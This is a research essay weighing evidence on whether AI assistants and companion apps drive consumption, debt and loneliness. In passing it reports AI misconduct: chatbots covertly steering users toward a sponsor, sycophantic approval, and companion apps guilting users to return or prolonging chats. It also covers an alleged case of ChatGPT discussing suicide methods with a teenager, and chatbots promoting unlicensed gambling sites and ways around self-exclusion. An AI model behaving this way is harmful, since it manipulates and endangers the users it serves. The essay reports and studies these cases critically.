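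### New wants or easier shopping

The tools that helped most answered questions. Everyone in the chatbot experiment had already contacted the shop about something it sold, so the chatbot didn't create their first interest. It may have told them whether a charger would fit their socket, or persuaded doubtful customers to buy. Fang and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the company didn't let them read the conversations.

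Product descriptions provide better evidence. Adding AI-written text to English-language descriptions raised sales by 6.5 per cent for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of description or none. It made no significant difference for products that already had fuller descriptions. The text seems to have helped mostly by giving customers information they lacked, because if polished prose created wants by itself, sales of both groups should have risen.

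Returns and customer ratings also suggest that the tools made shopping easier. Returns didn't rise with any of the tools that had returns data, and they fell by 3.9 per cent with the new descriptions. Ratings didn't get worse. These are imperfect measures of satisfaction, since people may keep a disappointing purchase if posting it back to another country costs too much, and many unhappy customers never leave a rating. But if the tools had persuaded many people to buy things that disappointed them, a full year of returns should have shown some sign of it.

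The gains were larger among people who had bought little from the site before. They know less about how the site works, so better help should matter more to them. They are also the most likely to have a regular shop somewhere else.

That makes it hard to know whether the chatbot added any spending. Out of every 1,000 people who asked a question, about 60 bought something without the chatbot and 73 with it. The 13 extra buyers could include people who would otherwise have bought the same charger from a different website, bought it a few months later, or gone without. Fang and colleagues saw only one company's sales, so they couldn't tell these three groups apart. Only the last group supports the affluenza account, and even those buyers may have spent less on something else that month.

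### Advertisements written by language models

A company can use a language model to write advertisements as well as answer questions. The model can write a different advertisement for every customer, instead of the few versions that human copywriters can produce. The motivational researchers Packard described looked for anxieties that whole groups of buyers shared, and a model might do the same for one person at a time.

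*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by a language model with advertisements written by people in two studies. In the first, 400 people saw advertisements aimed at their personality, for example at people who worry a lot. They preferred the model's version 51.1 per cent of the time and the human expert's version 48.9 per cent, which is effectively a tie. The second study used general appeals instead, such as an expert's approval or a product's popularity, and its 800 participants preferred the model's advertisements by 59.1 per cent to 40.9. Preferring an advertisement doesn't mean someone will buy the product, though, and neither study measured purchases.

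AI-written phone messages in the retail experiments made people buy slightly more. Staff had written about 2,000 different messages for millions of customers, and the model wrote nearly 2.7 million. Clicks rose by 3.1 per cent and the share of people who bought something by 3.0 per cent. But only 0.16 per cent of people bought anything after a message, so the increase amounts to one extra buyer for about every 21,000 people in the group, or one for about every 8,000 who received an AI-written message. The AI-written titles for Google advertisements did no better than the sellers' own, perhaps because the model left out words that shoppers search for.

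Unlike the chatbot, these messages reached people who hadn't asked for help, so they come closer to the advertising Hamilton and Denniss had in mind. Their effect was small, like that of the television commercials Shapiro and colleagues studied. The experiments date from the winter of 2023–24, and current models may write more persuasive messages. A message also competes with dozens of others on the same phone, and rival companies can buy the same models.

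### A household's total spending

Researchers would have to track a household's spending at all its shops to tell whether an assistant makes it buy more overall. The closest evidence is about an older kind of assistant. *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce* used purchase records from Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, to study people who began using its voice assistant, Tmall Genie. Their weekly spending on the site rose by 16.6 per cent in the first four months.

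That is a large increase in what each customer spent with one company, but customers chose when to start using the assistant. Someone may buy a voice assistant because they plan to shop more on Alibaba, and may then spend less elsewhere. The study found that the effect lasted longest for repeat purchases, but few people use more washing powder because it is convenient to reorder by voice.

Newer assistants also attract some customers more than others. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, studied a chatbot on Ctrip, China's largest online travel site, and found that Ctrip's established customers were the most likely to adopt it. If a travel company reported that people who use its chatbot spend more than people who don't, part of that gap would have existed before the chatbot was introduced.

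Industry forecasts have the opposite weakness, since they count all sales that assistants handle, including purchases people would have made anyway. Salvi and colleagues quote a forecast that AI shopping agents could bring in up to $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030. That could happen without any rise in household spending if people use agents to buy what they would otherwise have bought from a website.

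### Buying on credit

Hamilton and Denniss expected stimulated wants to lead to debt. Lenders usually offer instalment plans at a shop's checkout or in their own apps, so a person who goes from a chatbot to a shop sees the same offers as everyone else. An assistant could add to debt by sending more people to the checkout, or by suggesting four easy payments to someone who has just mentioned hesitating over a price. None of the experiments on selling recorded borrowing, so they provide no evidence on whether assistants increase debt.

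Instalment lending has grown. In *"Buy Now, Pay Later" Beyond "Pay in 4"*, a Federal Reserve note, Acree, Barnes and colleagues (2026) put it at $156.7 billion in the United States in 2025. That total includes $23.7 billion from Cash App Borrow, which lends people cash, but Scripps News' *Americans spent more than $160 billion last year* (2026) rounded the total up and described all of it as spending. Half of the total was interest-free "pay in 4" plans, in which the buyer pays a quarter at the checkout and the rest in three instalments over six weeks.

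Chatbots can't have started the boom in pay-in-four lending. This lending grew from $2.7 billion in 2019 to about $45 billion in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is Buy Now, Pay Later?*, and ChatGPT began linking to shops only in August 2024. The lending has since grown by nearly 80 per cent, much more slowly than before.

The Federal Reserve also asked nearly 13,000 Americans how they used pay-in-four plans in 2025. Sixteen per cent had used one in the past year. The table gives the share of these users who had bought each kind of thing with a plan:

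| Purchase | Income under $50,000 | $50,000–$99,999 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing or accessories | 51% | 50% | 44% |
| Electronics | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| Groceries or food delivery | 29% | 19% | 9% |
| Travel | 13% | 23% | 24% |

Some of this borrowing covers necessities, especially among poorer users. It is hard to tell how much, because the survey counted people rather than dollars. It also put groceries in the same category as delivered pizza, and its "clothing" category included both school shoes and an extra handbag. When asked for their reasons, 87 per cent of users said they wanted to spread out the payments and 82 per cent mentioned convenience.

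Savings are a better guide to who borrows. Among adults who could cover an emergency of less than $100 from savings, 31 per cent had used a plan, compared with 8 per cent of those who could cover $2,000 or more. At a webinar reported by Spotlight on Poverty, Federal Reserve economist Alicia Lloro described financial fragility as the strongest predictor of use. About a quarter of users had paid late at least once in the year, and 11 per cent had incurred a bank charge because their account held too little to cover an instalment. People who used the plans for food were more likely to have these problems, even compared with others on similar incomes.

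A family that pays for groceries in four instalments because its wages have run out is borrowing to meet a basic need, not a manufactured want. Battin and Ramsay made much the same objection to Hamilton's account of Australian mortgages. Anyone attributing part of this debt to chatbots would first have to separate such families from people who borrowed for something a chatbot persuaded them to buy.

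Companion apps take money from users more directly. A subscription of $10 a month comes to $120 a year, more than 20 times what Fang and colleagues estimated for all the retailer's tools together. But it may replace another subscription, such as one to a game or film service, and so add nothing to the household's spending. The risk of debt falls mainly on the few users who repeatedly buy gifts and pictures. The companion trials measured attachment, time and messages, so they can't show whether a more affectionate companion leads those users to spend more than they can afford.

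Assistants might also help people out of debt, for example by explaining which loan to pay off first or drafting a letter to a lender. A trial could test both possibilities. Researchers would randomly give some households an assistant that helps with shopping, others one that helps with budgeting, and the rest neither. They would then follow every household's bank accounts and credit records for a year or two. The Canadian lottery study shows that researchers can use public records to detect financial distress across thousands of households, but the studies of AI selling record, at most, what people bought from the shop being studied.

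### Talking people out of a purchase

The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested were good at putting people off books. They did it to help a sponsor, but a chatbot could use similar caveats to make someone reconsider buying an expensive coffee machine. It could also save people money by explaining how to mend a dishwasher they were about to replace.

In July 2026, a survey of 2,338 American adults by Semrush, a marketing software company, found that 57.5 per cent of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had decided against a purchase because of something a chatbot told them. The same percentage said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) explains why these figures do not show that the two effects cancel out.

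The survey asked whether each thing had ever happened. If a chatbot changes someone's mind with probability q each time they ask about a purchase, the chance that it has happened at least once after m purchases is:

1 − (1 − q)^m

The result is about 58 per cent whether q is 4.2 per cent with 20 purchases or 16 per cent with five. The same survey answer therefore fits an assistant that rarely changes anyone's mind and one that does so almost four times as often. People's memories of why they didn't buy something are also unreliable, and some people will have "decided against a purchase" by choosing a different brand, which again only redirects demand.

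Tannenbaum looked for the effect in real conversations and found very little sign of it. In 52 of 67 conversations about buying something, the assistant suggested options or places to buy. Once, it steered a user away from a particular hotel towards others nearer the centre of Rome. It never advised anyone to give up or postpone the purchase. But 38 of the conversations were about somewhere to stay, and a traveller asking for a hotel would not expect advice against booking one. The sample came from a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, a single AI assistant classified the conversations, and the data end in July 2025. The conversations also rarely include the user's decision. In 49 of the 67, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase after the assistant's reply.

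Sycophancy is another reason to doubt that assistants restrain spending much by default. A person who asks whether they deserve a new car after a hard year is asking for approval, and the models Cheng and colleagues tested gave approval readily. A user who wants an honest objection may have to ask for one.

If advertisers pay a company by the click, the company may also lose a few dollars when its assistant tells a user that their old mattress will last another five years.

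## Overuse, distress and wellbeing among users

The final claim in the affluenza account is that people end up no better off for what they consume. People who rely on companion chatbots tend to be less happy than other users. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a newsletter article about a survey of Character.AI users, reports a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and using the app mainly for companionship. That is more than twice as strong as the link between materialism and low wellbeing. But the correlation could arise because chatbots make people unhappy or because unhappy people seek out chatbots.

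### Why people start

Lonely people do choose companion apps. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that 19.5 per cent of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT reviews. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness also rated Replika higher, giving it 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 from other reviewers.

The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed mostly used general-purpose assistants because they lacked other help. Some had given up therapy because of the cost, or had lost touch with their therapist and friends after a move. Others had friends but didn't want to tire them with complaints. One said of talking to a chatbot, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". Most had first used the assistants for work or study and then began discussing personal matters, often without noticing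 the change.

If one of these people is still unhappy a year later, the missing therapist explains it at least as well as the chatbot does.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people.

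The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control. They measured the first two at the start but didn't measure the other two until a week later, so the starting figure for dependence already included any that developed in the first few days.

Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. People who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it also did worse, and tended to be more dependent on it.

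The link with heavy use is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how far to go beyond the five minutes. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and also finish the month lonelier. To test the effect of heavy use, the team would have had to assign some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

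The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, reports that participants on the whole were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the four weeks. Without a comparison group, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The companion paper also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time chatting. Matching users by time spent undoes the randomisation. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone talk for five minutes longer. A person who talks for ten minutes by voice would have talked for five by text. If lonelier people talk more, people who talk for ten minutes by voice will be less lonely than people who type for ten minutes, and voice will seem to help. The comparison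 of whole groups avoids this problem, and it found no significant difference. With about 330 people in each group, though, it could have missed a small effect.

A later paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), looked at whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. According to its full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. This is evidence about what people want rather than how they feel.

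### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes on a single activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after:

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
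| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as a human stranger. The paper also reports that it did better than YouTube, but the evidence for that is weak. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, and the published test results suggest that a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

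In a larger, week-long experiment, one group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while another only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session, from 36.6 to 30.7. A separate group had predicted a fall of 4.4 points.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day, because the people who chatted did not start new sessions consistently less lonely than the people who never chatted. Their average loneliness score before a session was 36.6, while the comparison group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days the paper gives. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups over the week, perhaps because people felt that the daily questions showed some concern for them.

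A third experiment tested what causes the relief. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a caring companion and by 2.1 with an assistant told to be formal and unemotional. It didn't fall at all with a chatbot that could only do things like arithmetic and grammar. The companion's users rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100, compared with 25 among the assistant's users, and feeling heard accounted for most of the difference in loneliness. The warmth that a company might add to keep people talking therefore also makes them less lonely.

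This comfort counts as a benefit under the test for a manufactured want, as long as the chatbot didn't cause the loneliness. It also exceeded what people predicted, the reverse of the perfume buyers' experience. But the participants were paid volunteers, and most were not very lonely to begin with.

Longer trials have found less benefit. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, using Replika for three weeks had no significant overall effect on people's social health compared with playing word games. The four-week British trial found that warm models did no more for emotional health than cold ones. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had new university students text either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer, and only texting the peer significantly reduced loneliness, 404 Media reported.

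### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of chatbots by having people stop using them. The team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

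About 84 per cent of these users said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Although they were not companion users, the people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood, wider wellbeing and time spent working did not change detectably.

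Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants replace small exchanges that people would otherwise have with each other. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. In written answers at the end, 7.7 per cent of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would normally have sought from AI. But 42 per cent said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

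If this explanation is right, an assistant that doesn't flatter people or try to keep them talking can still make someone slightly lonelier, just by being more convenient than a colleague. A company that wants more engagement might make the effect worse, but so might one that cares only about giving quick and accurate answers.

The result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.028, and the researchers designed the study to detect effects three times as large. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel better for it. By the end of the trial, 26 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, though adjusting for this gave a similar estimate.

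Two weeks after the trial, the group that had stopped for longer was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. It also reported using AI less, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups. This makes it harder to explain why the benefit lasted.

In the trial, the time people normally spent with AI each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping. If more hours did more harm, the heaviest users should have benefited the most. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

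### Following users for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. The year-long study mentioned earlier, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed 2,149 adults in four Western countries. Its results depend on how loneliness was measured. When the measure was a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using them didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

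A single question picks up passing moods, so it may detect short-lived effects that the broader measure misses, but it is also noisier. Causation may run in both directions, as it seems to for materialism and loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed people twice, a year apart. Heavy use of Character.AI in the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing in the second, once the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing and current use. People who were still using chatbots heavily at the end of the year tended to have lower wellbeing. But the second survey measured current use and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which affected the other.

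The researchers suggest that companions take the place of human company. In their data, a person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people face to face. Each standard deviation of face-to-face time went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed effect:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

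That is very small, and it is valid only if the study has the direction of cause and effect right. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends first and open the app afterwards. The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants between the surveys, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users and the happiest people were the least likely to return. The researchers corrected for this as far as their data allowed.

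### Kinds of user

An average could be near zero because some people benefit and others suffer. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, a study from November, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for distinct groups among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. They used latent profile analysis, which models a sample as a mixture of unobserved groups, each with its own typical scores, and finds the groups that best fit the data.

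The scores came from five questionnaires. These covered how useful people found the AI, how enriching the exchange felt, how in tune with the AI they felt, how far they thought it could have feelings, and how much it seemed part of themselves. Sahandi and Banks settled on five groups and then compared their loneliness and the closeness they got from using the AI, both on seven-point scales:

| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Closeness |
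|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, which would be surprising if attachment were mainly a symptom or cause of isolation. They also found the AI the most useful and, on average, were undecided about whether it could feel anything. Weekly hours of use were not significantly linked to loneliness.

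But the most attached group contained only about 30 people, and group membership accounted for just 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness. It accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in closeness, but this is partly because the two measures overlap. People who say they feel in tune with an AI are likely to say that using it makes them feel close and connected. The survey also covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had become attached, felt worse and quit.

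Sahandi and Banks list an earlier study of companion chatbots, by Liu and colleagues, that sorted people by their use, loneliness and problematic use. It found seven groups, including "Fulfilled Dependent", "Lonely Light" and "Socially Challenged Frequent" users. The names suggest that a person can depend on a chatbot without being lonely, or be lonely and hardly use one. A company that flagged users only by their hours of use would therefore flag many contented people and miss many unhappy ones.

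### How large the effects are

The table puts the main results in standard deviations, which makes different questionnaires roughly comparable.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | Just after talking to a caring companion with just before | Loneliness −0.30 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Just after each daily chat with just before | Loneliness −0.20 |
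| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | Loneliness −0.10 |
| British trial of warm and cold models | A month with a warm model with a month with a cold one | Emotional health 0.00 |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Heavier with lighter users at the start of the year | Wellbeing a year later −0.03, not clearly different from zero |

The relief from one chat is two or three times as large as the improvement from giving up AI for two weeks, but it fades quickly. The two results are compatible, because a person could feel better after every chat and still be slightly lonelier overall if the chats replaced calls to other people.

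An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is too small to notice in one person, since it would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, but it could still matter across many people. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and we call people severely lonely if they are at least two standard deviations above average, which describes 2.3 per cent of people. If using AI made everyone lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would rise to 2.9 per cent, or about 6,000 more severely lonely people per million users. This assumes the effect Zhao and colleagues found is real, applies equally to everyone and works in reverse when people start using AI.

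### A small share of a very large number

Severe reliance is rare among users of general-purpose assistants. The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and more than a billion by August 2026.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion |
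|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |

The last column assumes the shares have stayed the same, although OpenAI has changed its models since. One person may also appear in more than one row.

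Anything this rare is hard to count. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 users are over-attached, and OpenAI's method finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 150 people, or 0.15 per cent, and two thirds of them would be mistakes. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could greatly change its figures. The estimates could also be too low, because people don't always tell a chatbot how they feel. Each estimate covers a single week, so the number affected over a year must be higher unless the same people are affected every week.

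These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in 20 seriously thinks about suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis. OpenAI is responsible for how ChatGPT answers them. If ChatGPT made things worse for just one in 100 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, it would harm 12,000 people in a week. An experiment with 1,000 ordinary volunteers would probably include only one or two such people, so it could easily show no average harm even if harm on that scale was occurring.

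Companion apps are likely to have a higher share of attached users, since they sell attachment. In the chat logs described in *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, 93 per cent of users had at least one conversation in which they treated the chatbot as a companion. On ChatGPT, relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9 per cent of messages, according to a study of 1.1 million conversations cited by Zhao and colleagues. But people who treat a chatbot as a companion don't necessarily depend on it, and no estimate like OpenAI's exists for companion apps.

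### Deaths, delusions and the courts

Some families say a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. A judge allowed most of her case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families.

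The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying the boy had broken its terms of use and ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The same month, seven more lawsuits accused the company of releasing a dangerously flattering product. Four concerned suicides, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions.

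A complaint is one side's account. A judge who refuses to dismiss it has decided only that the law might offer a remedy if the allegations are true. A settlement usually leaves open who was at fault. Even a verdict for a family would mean only that a jury thought the product more likely than not helped cause one death. It would not show how often such deaths happen.

The lawsuits can still produce evidence that surveys can't, because courts can order a company to hand over complete conversations, safety test results and internal messages about engagement targets. These records could show whether staff knew that a feature which kept people talking was also harming some of them.

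## Where the comparison with advertising fails

Comparison with other people is the best-supported link in the affluenza account, and also the one chatbots seem least likely to reproduce. Neighbours can see a new barbecue, but a conversation with Replika or Claude usually has no audience, and the neighbours can't tell who pays for the better plan.

### Keeping up at school and at work

Private use of an AI assistant can still have public results, such as a pupil's marks. High marks are partly a positional good because universities compare applicants.

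Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, tested whether this makes parents want AI for their children. In the main experiment, they asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI plan, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Each parent named a price for four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI. Depending on the price they named, parents could receive either the subscription or money.

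Parents offered over 60 per cent more for AI when 80 per cent of other teenagers used it than when 20 per cent did. About half of the parents had read that pupils with unrestricted access to GPT later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. After reading this, they thought on average that AI harmed such skills. They still offered about as much for it as the other parents did, but 57 per cent of them would have preferred that no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

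Many parents would therefore pay for something they would rather no child had, as Frank's families pay for bigger houses to get into better schools. The parents don't seem to have taken the product's popularity as a sign of quality. In a separate experiment, parents who learned that more teenagers used AI didn't think any better of the product.

The 60 per cent figure may be somewhat high, because parents who saw all four situations could easily guess that their answers were supposed to change. When the researchers showed each parent only one situation, the average offer was $17.98 at the lowest level of use and $26.02 at the highest, a rise of 45 per cent. Both are far below the full price of $60, so probably few of these parents would have paid it. A stronger warning reduced parents' offers, but they still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

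In 2026, employees at some technology companies could see which of their colleagues used AI most. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens, or small pieces of text, they put through AI models. It showed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, calculated that the leader's use alone could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported it. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reported that some Amazon staff gave an AI tool trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. The company had told them that the ranking wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but one employee still described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

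This is close to conspicuous consumption, except that the employer pays. Sellers also encouraged it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Hamilton complained that advertisers present opulence as normal, and Huang presented heavy token use as normal in much the same way.

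Heavy use is not a reliable status symbol, though. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied on AI less when the person evaluating them could see it. People seem to show off or hide their use depending on what they think their boss admires.

Others feel pushed to use AI without any leaderboard. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that even students who would rather not use AI feel they must, to meet employers' demands. In *The Comparative Trap*, Zhang and Lee (2026) analysed data from 396 Chinese users and found that those who compared themselves more with others had more trouble controlling their AI use, partly through a fear of missing out. These correlations can't show that comparison "drives" the problem, as Zhang and Lee put it in their subtitle, because anxiety may lead people both to compare themselves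 more and to have more trouble controlling their AI use.

All this evidence concerns work and study. Someone who talks to an AI companion late at night gains no advantage over the neighbours and may not want them to know about it.

### What an hour of chat costs

The consumers Hamilton describes ended up in debt, but most chatbot users can't spend enough on chatting to do the same. A person who pays $20 a month and chats for an hour a day pays about 66 cents an hour. If they value an hour of free time at $10, a year of daily chats takes $3,650 worth of their time and costs $240.

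People can't borrow time as they borrow money, although they can take it from sleep, so time lost to an assistant can't build up from year to year as debt does. An hour with an assistant also may not be a loss at all if the person would otherwise have spent it watching television.

A price makes people stop and think. The man who buys the $1,299 barbecue sees the price first, but a person on a flat subscription doesn't see a price for the next hour of chat and never gets a bill for it. Uber's experience suggests that such bills matter. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month.

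### Who starts the conversation

An advertisement interrupts people, while a chatbot normally waits for someone to write. People who ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet already want it to work, and nobody had to manufacture that want. This is probably the strongest reason not to treat ordinary use of assistants as a form of affluenza.

The contrast with advertising is weaker for people who come back many times a day, because their habit of opening the app may come from using it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. A long record of requests therefore doesn't prove that the user independently wanted everything they asked for. The same is true of the repeat purchases Arrington discusses.

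Companion apps, too, sometimes contact the user first. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of several such apps, describes messages that express concern when the user has been away. In Replika, the companion's avatar appears in the background of the subscription screen, and it responds warmly when the user buys things for it. The farewell studies found that chatbots can also try to prolong a conversation, whoever began it.

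### An adviser or a seller

People know that a car advertisement comes from a company that wants to sell cars, so they can discount it. They go to an assistant for advice, which could make AI more influential than advertising, as the experiment with sponsored books suggested.

A better comparison might be a financial adviser who earns commission. The client explains their circumstances, and the adviser recommends whatever pays best. Britain decided that telling clients about these payments was not enough, and since the end of 2012 it has banned commission on most new investment advice to the public. An assistant that takes no money from the companies it recommends doesn't have this conflict, though its maker may still want people to use it more.

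Trust also gives a company something to lose. A shopper who catches an advertiser exaggerating may avoid that brand, but one who catches an assistant steering them towards a sponsor may stop asking it about their health and job as well. This risk restrains a company only if users are likely to notice the steering, and in the book experiment most didn't.

### Hearing only one voice

Hayek thought no seller could determine what people want, partly because rival sellers were trying to influence them too. Someone who sees an advertisement for one car will soon see one for another, but in a chat, a single assistant may describe all the cars.

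Companies also can't respond to what a chatbot says about their products if they don't see it. If a company makes a false claim about a competitor on television, the competitor can complain or sue. If a chatbot gives a customer an unfairly lukewarm account of a product, the product's maker will probably never know. Outsiders may also find chatbot conversations harder to study than the magazine advertisements Packard could read. Li and colleagues note that many people can inspect a public post, but a tailored exchange may be visible mainly to the user and the provider.

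One assistant may also fill several roles. If it remembers past conversations, something a user says about a divorce could affect what it recommends when they ask about holidays. That might improve its advice, or it might help a company find when someone is easiest to persuade. Li and colleagues present this as a risk to test for and don't claim to have observed it.

Users can still get a second opinion from another company's assistant in a minute, often for free, which is easier than visiting a second car dealer. But they have to decide to get one, whereas they see rival advertisements without looking for them. A user who has spent a year telling one assistant about their life also has to start again with the next.

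### Arguing against the sale

An assistant can tell people to keep their old car, which no car advertisement does. It can also refuse to help with something harmful. Assistants could therefore reduce consumption, a possibility the affluenza account doesn't include. There is little evidence so far that they often talk people out of buying things.

Chatbots also don't reliably refuse requests, even when there is a strong case for refusing. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes two weeks of tests on seven chatbots in ten European countries. Reporters asked for information such as which online casinos had the biggest bonuses, or which sites didn't check a customer's age. Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed sites and ways around self-exclusion schemes, which let problem gamblers bar themselves from betting. The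 chatbots didn't create the want, since the reporters had asked for this, but they served a want that a gambler who had signed up for self-exclusion would probably rather not have.

### Chatbots and slot machines

Slot machines may be a closer model for chatbots than advertising is, because they keep people playing without making them compare themselves with their neighbours. Slot machines and chatbots are also both fast and have no natural place to stop.

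A chatbot gives a usable reply to almost every message, whereas a slot machine pays out only sometimes, and the player can't tell when. In *Effects of Reinforcement Rate and Interval on Online Slot Machine Immersion* (2026), for example, people played simulated machines that rewarded them on either 36 or 9 per cent of spins. Psychologists have known for decades that behaviour learned through occasional rewards fades slowly when the rewards stop.

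For some users, that reliability may be the attraction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) studied accounts by people who felt addicted to chatbots and linked their dependence to getting whatever they asked for with very little effort. Of the paper's three types of addiction, escapist roleplay seems closest to the machine zone that Schüll's gamblers described. Pseudosocial companionship depends on attachment to a character, which a slot machine hardly offers. In an epistemic rabbit hole, each answer leads to another question, much as one encyclopedia article leads to the next.

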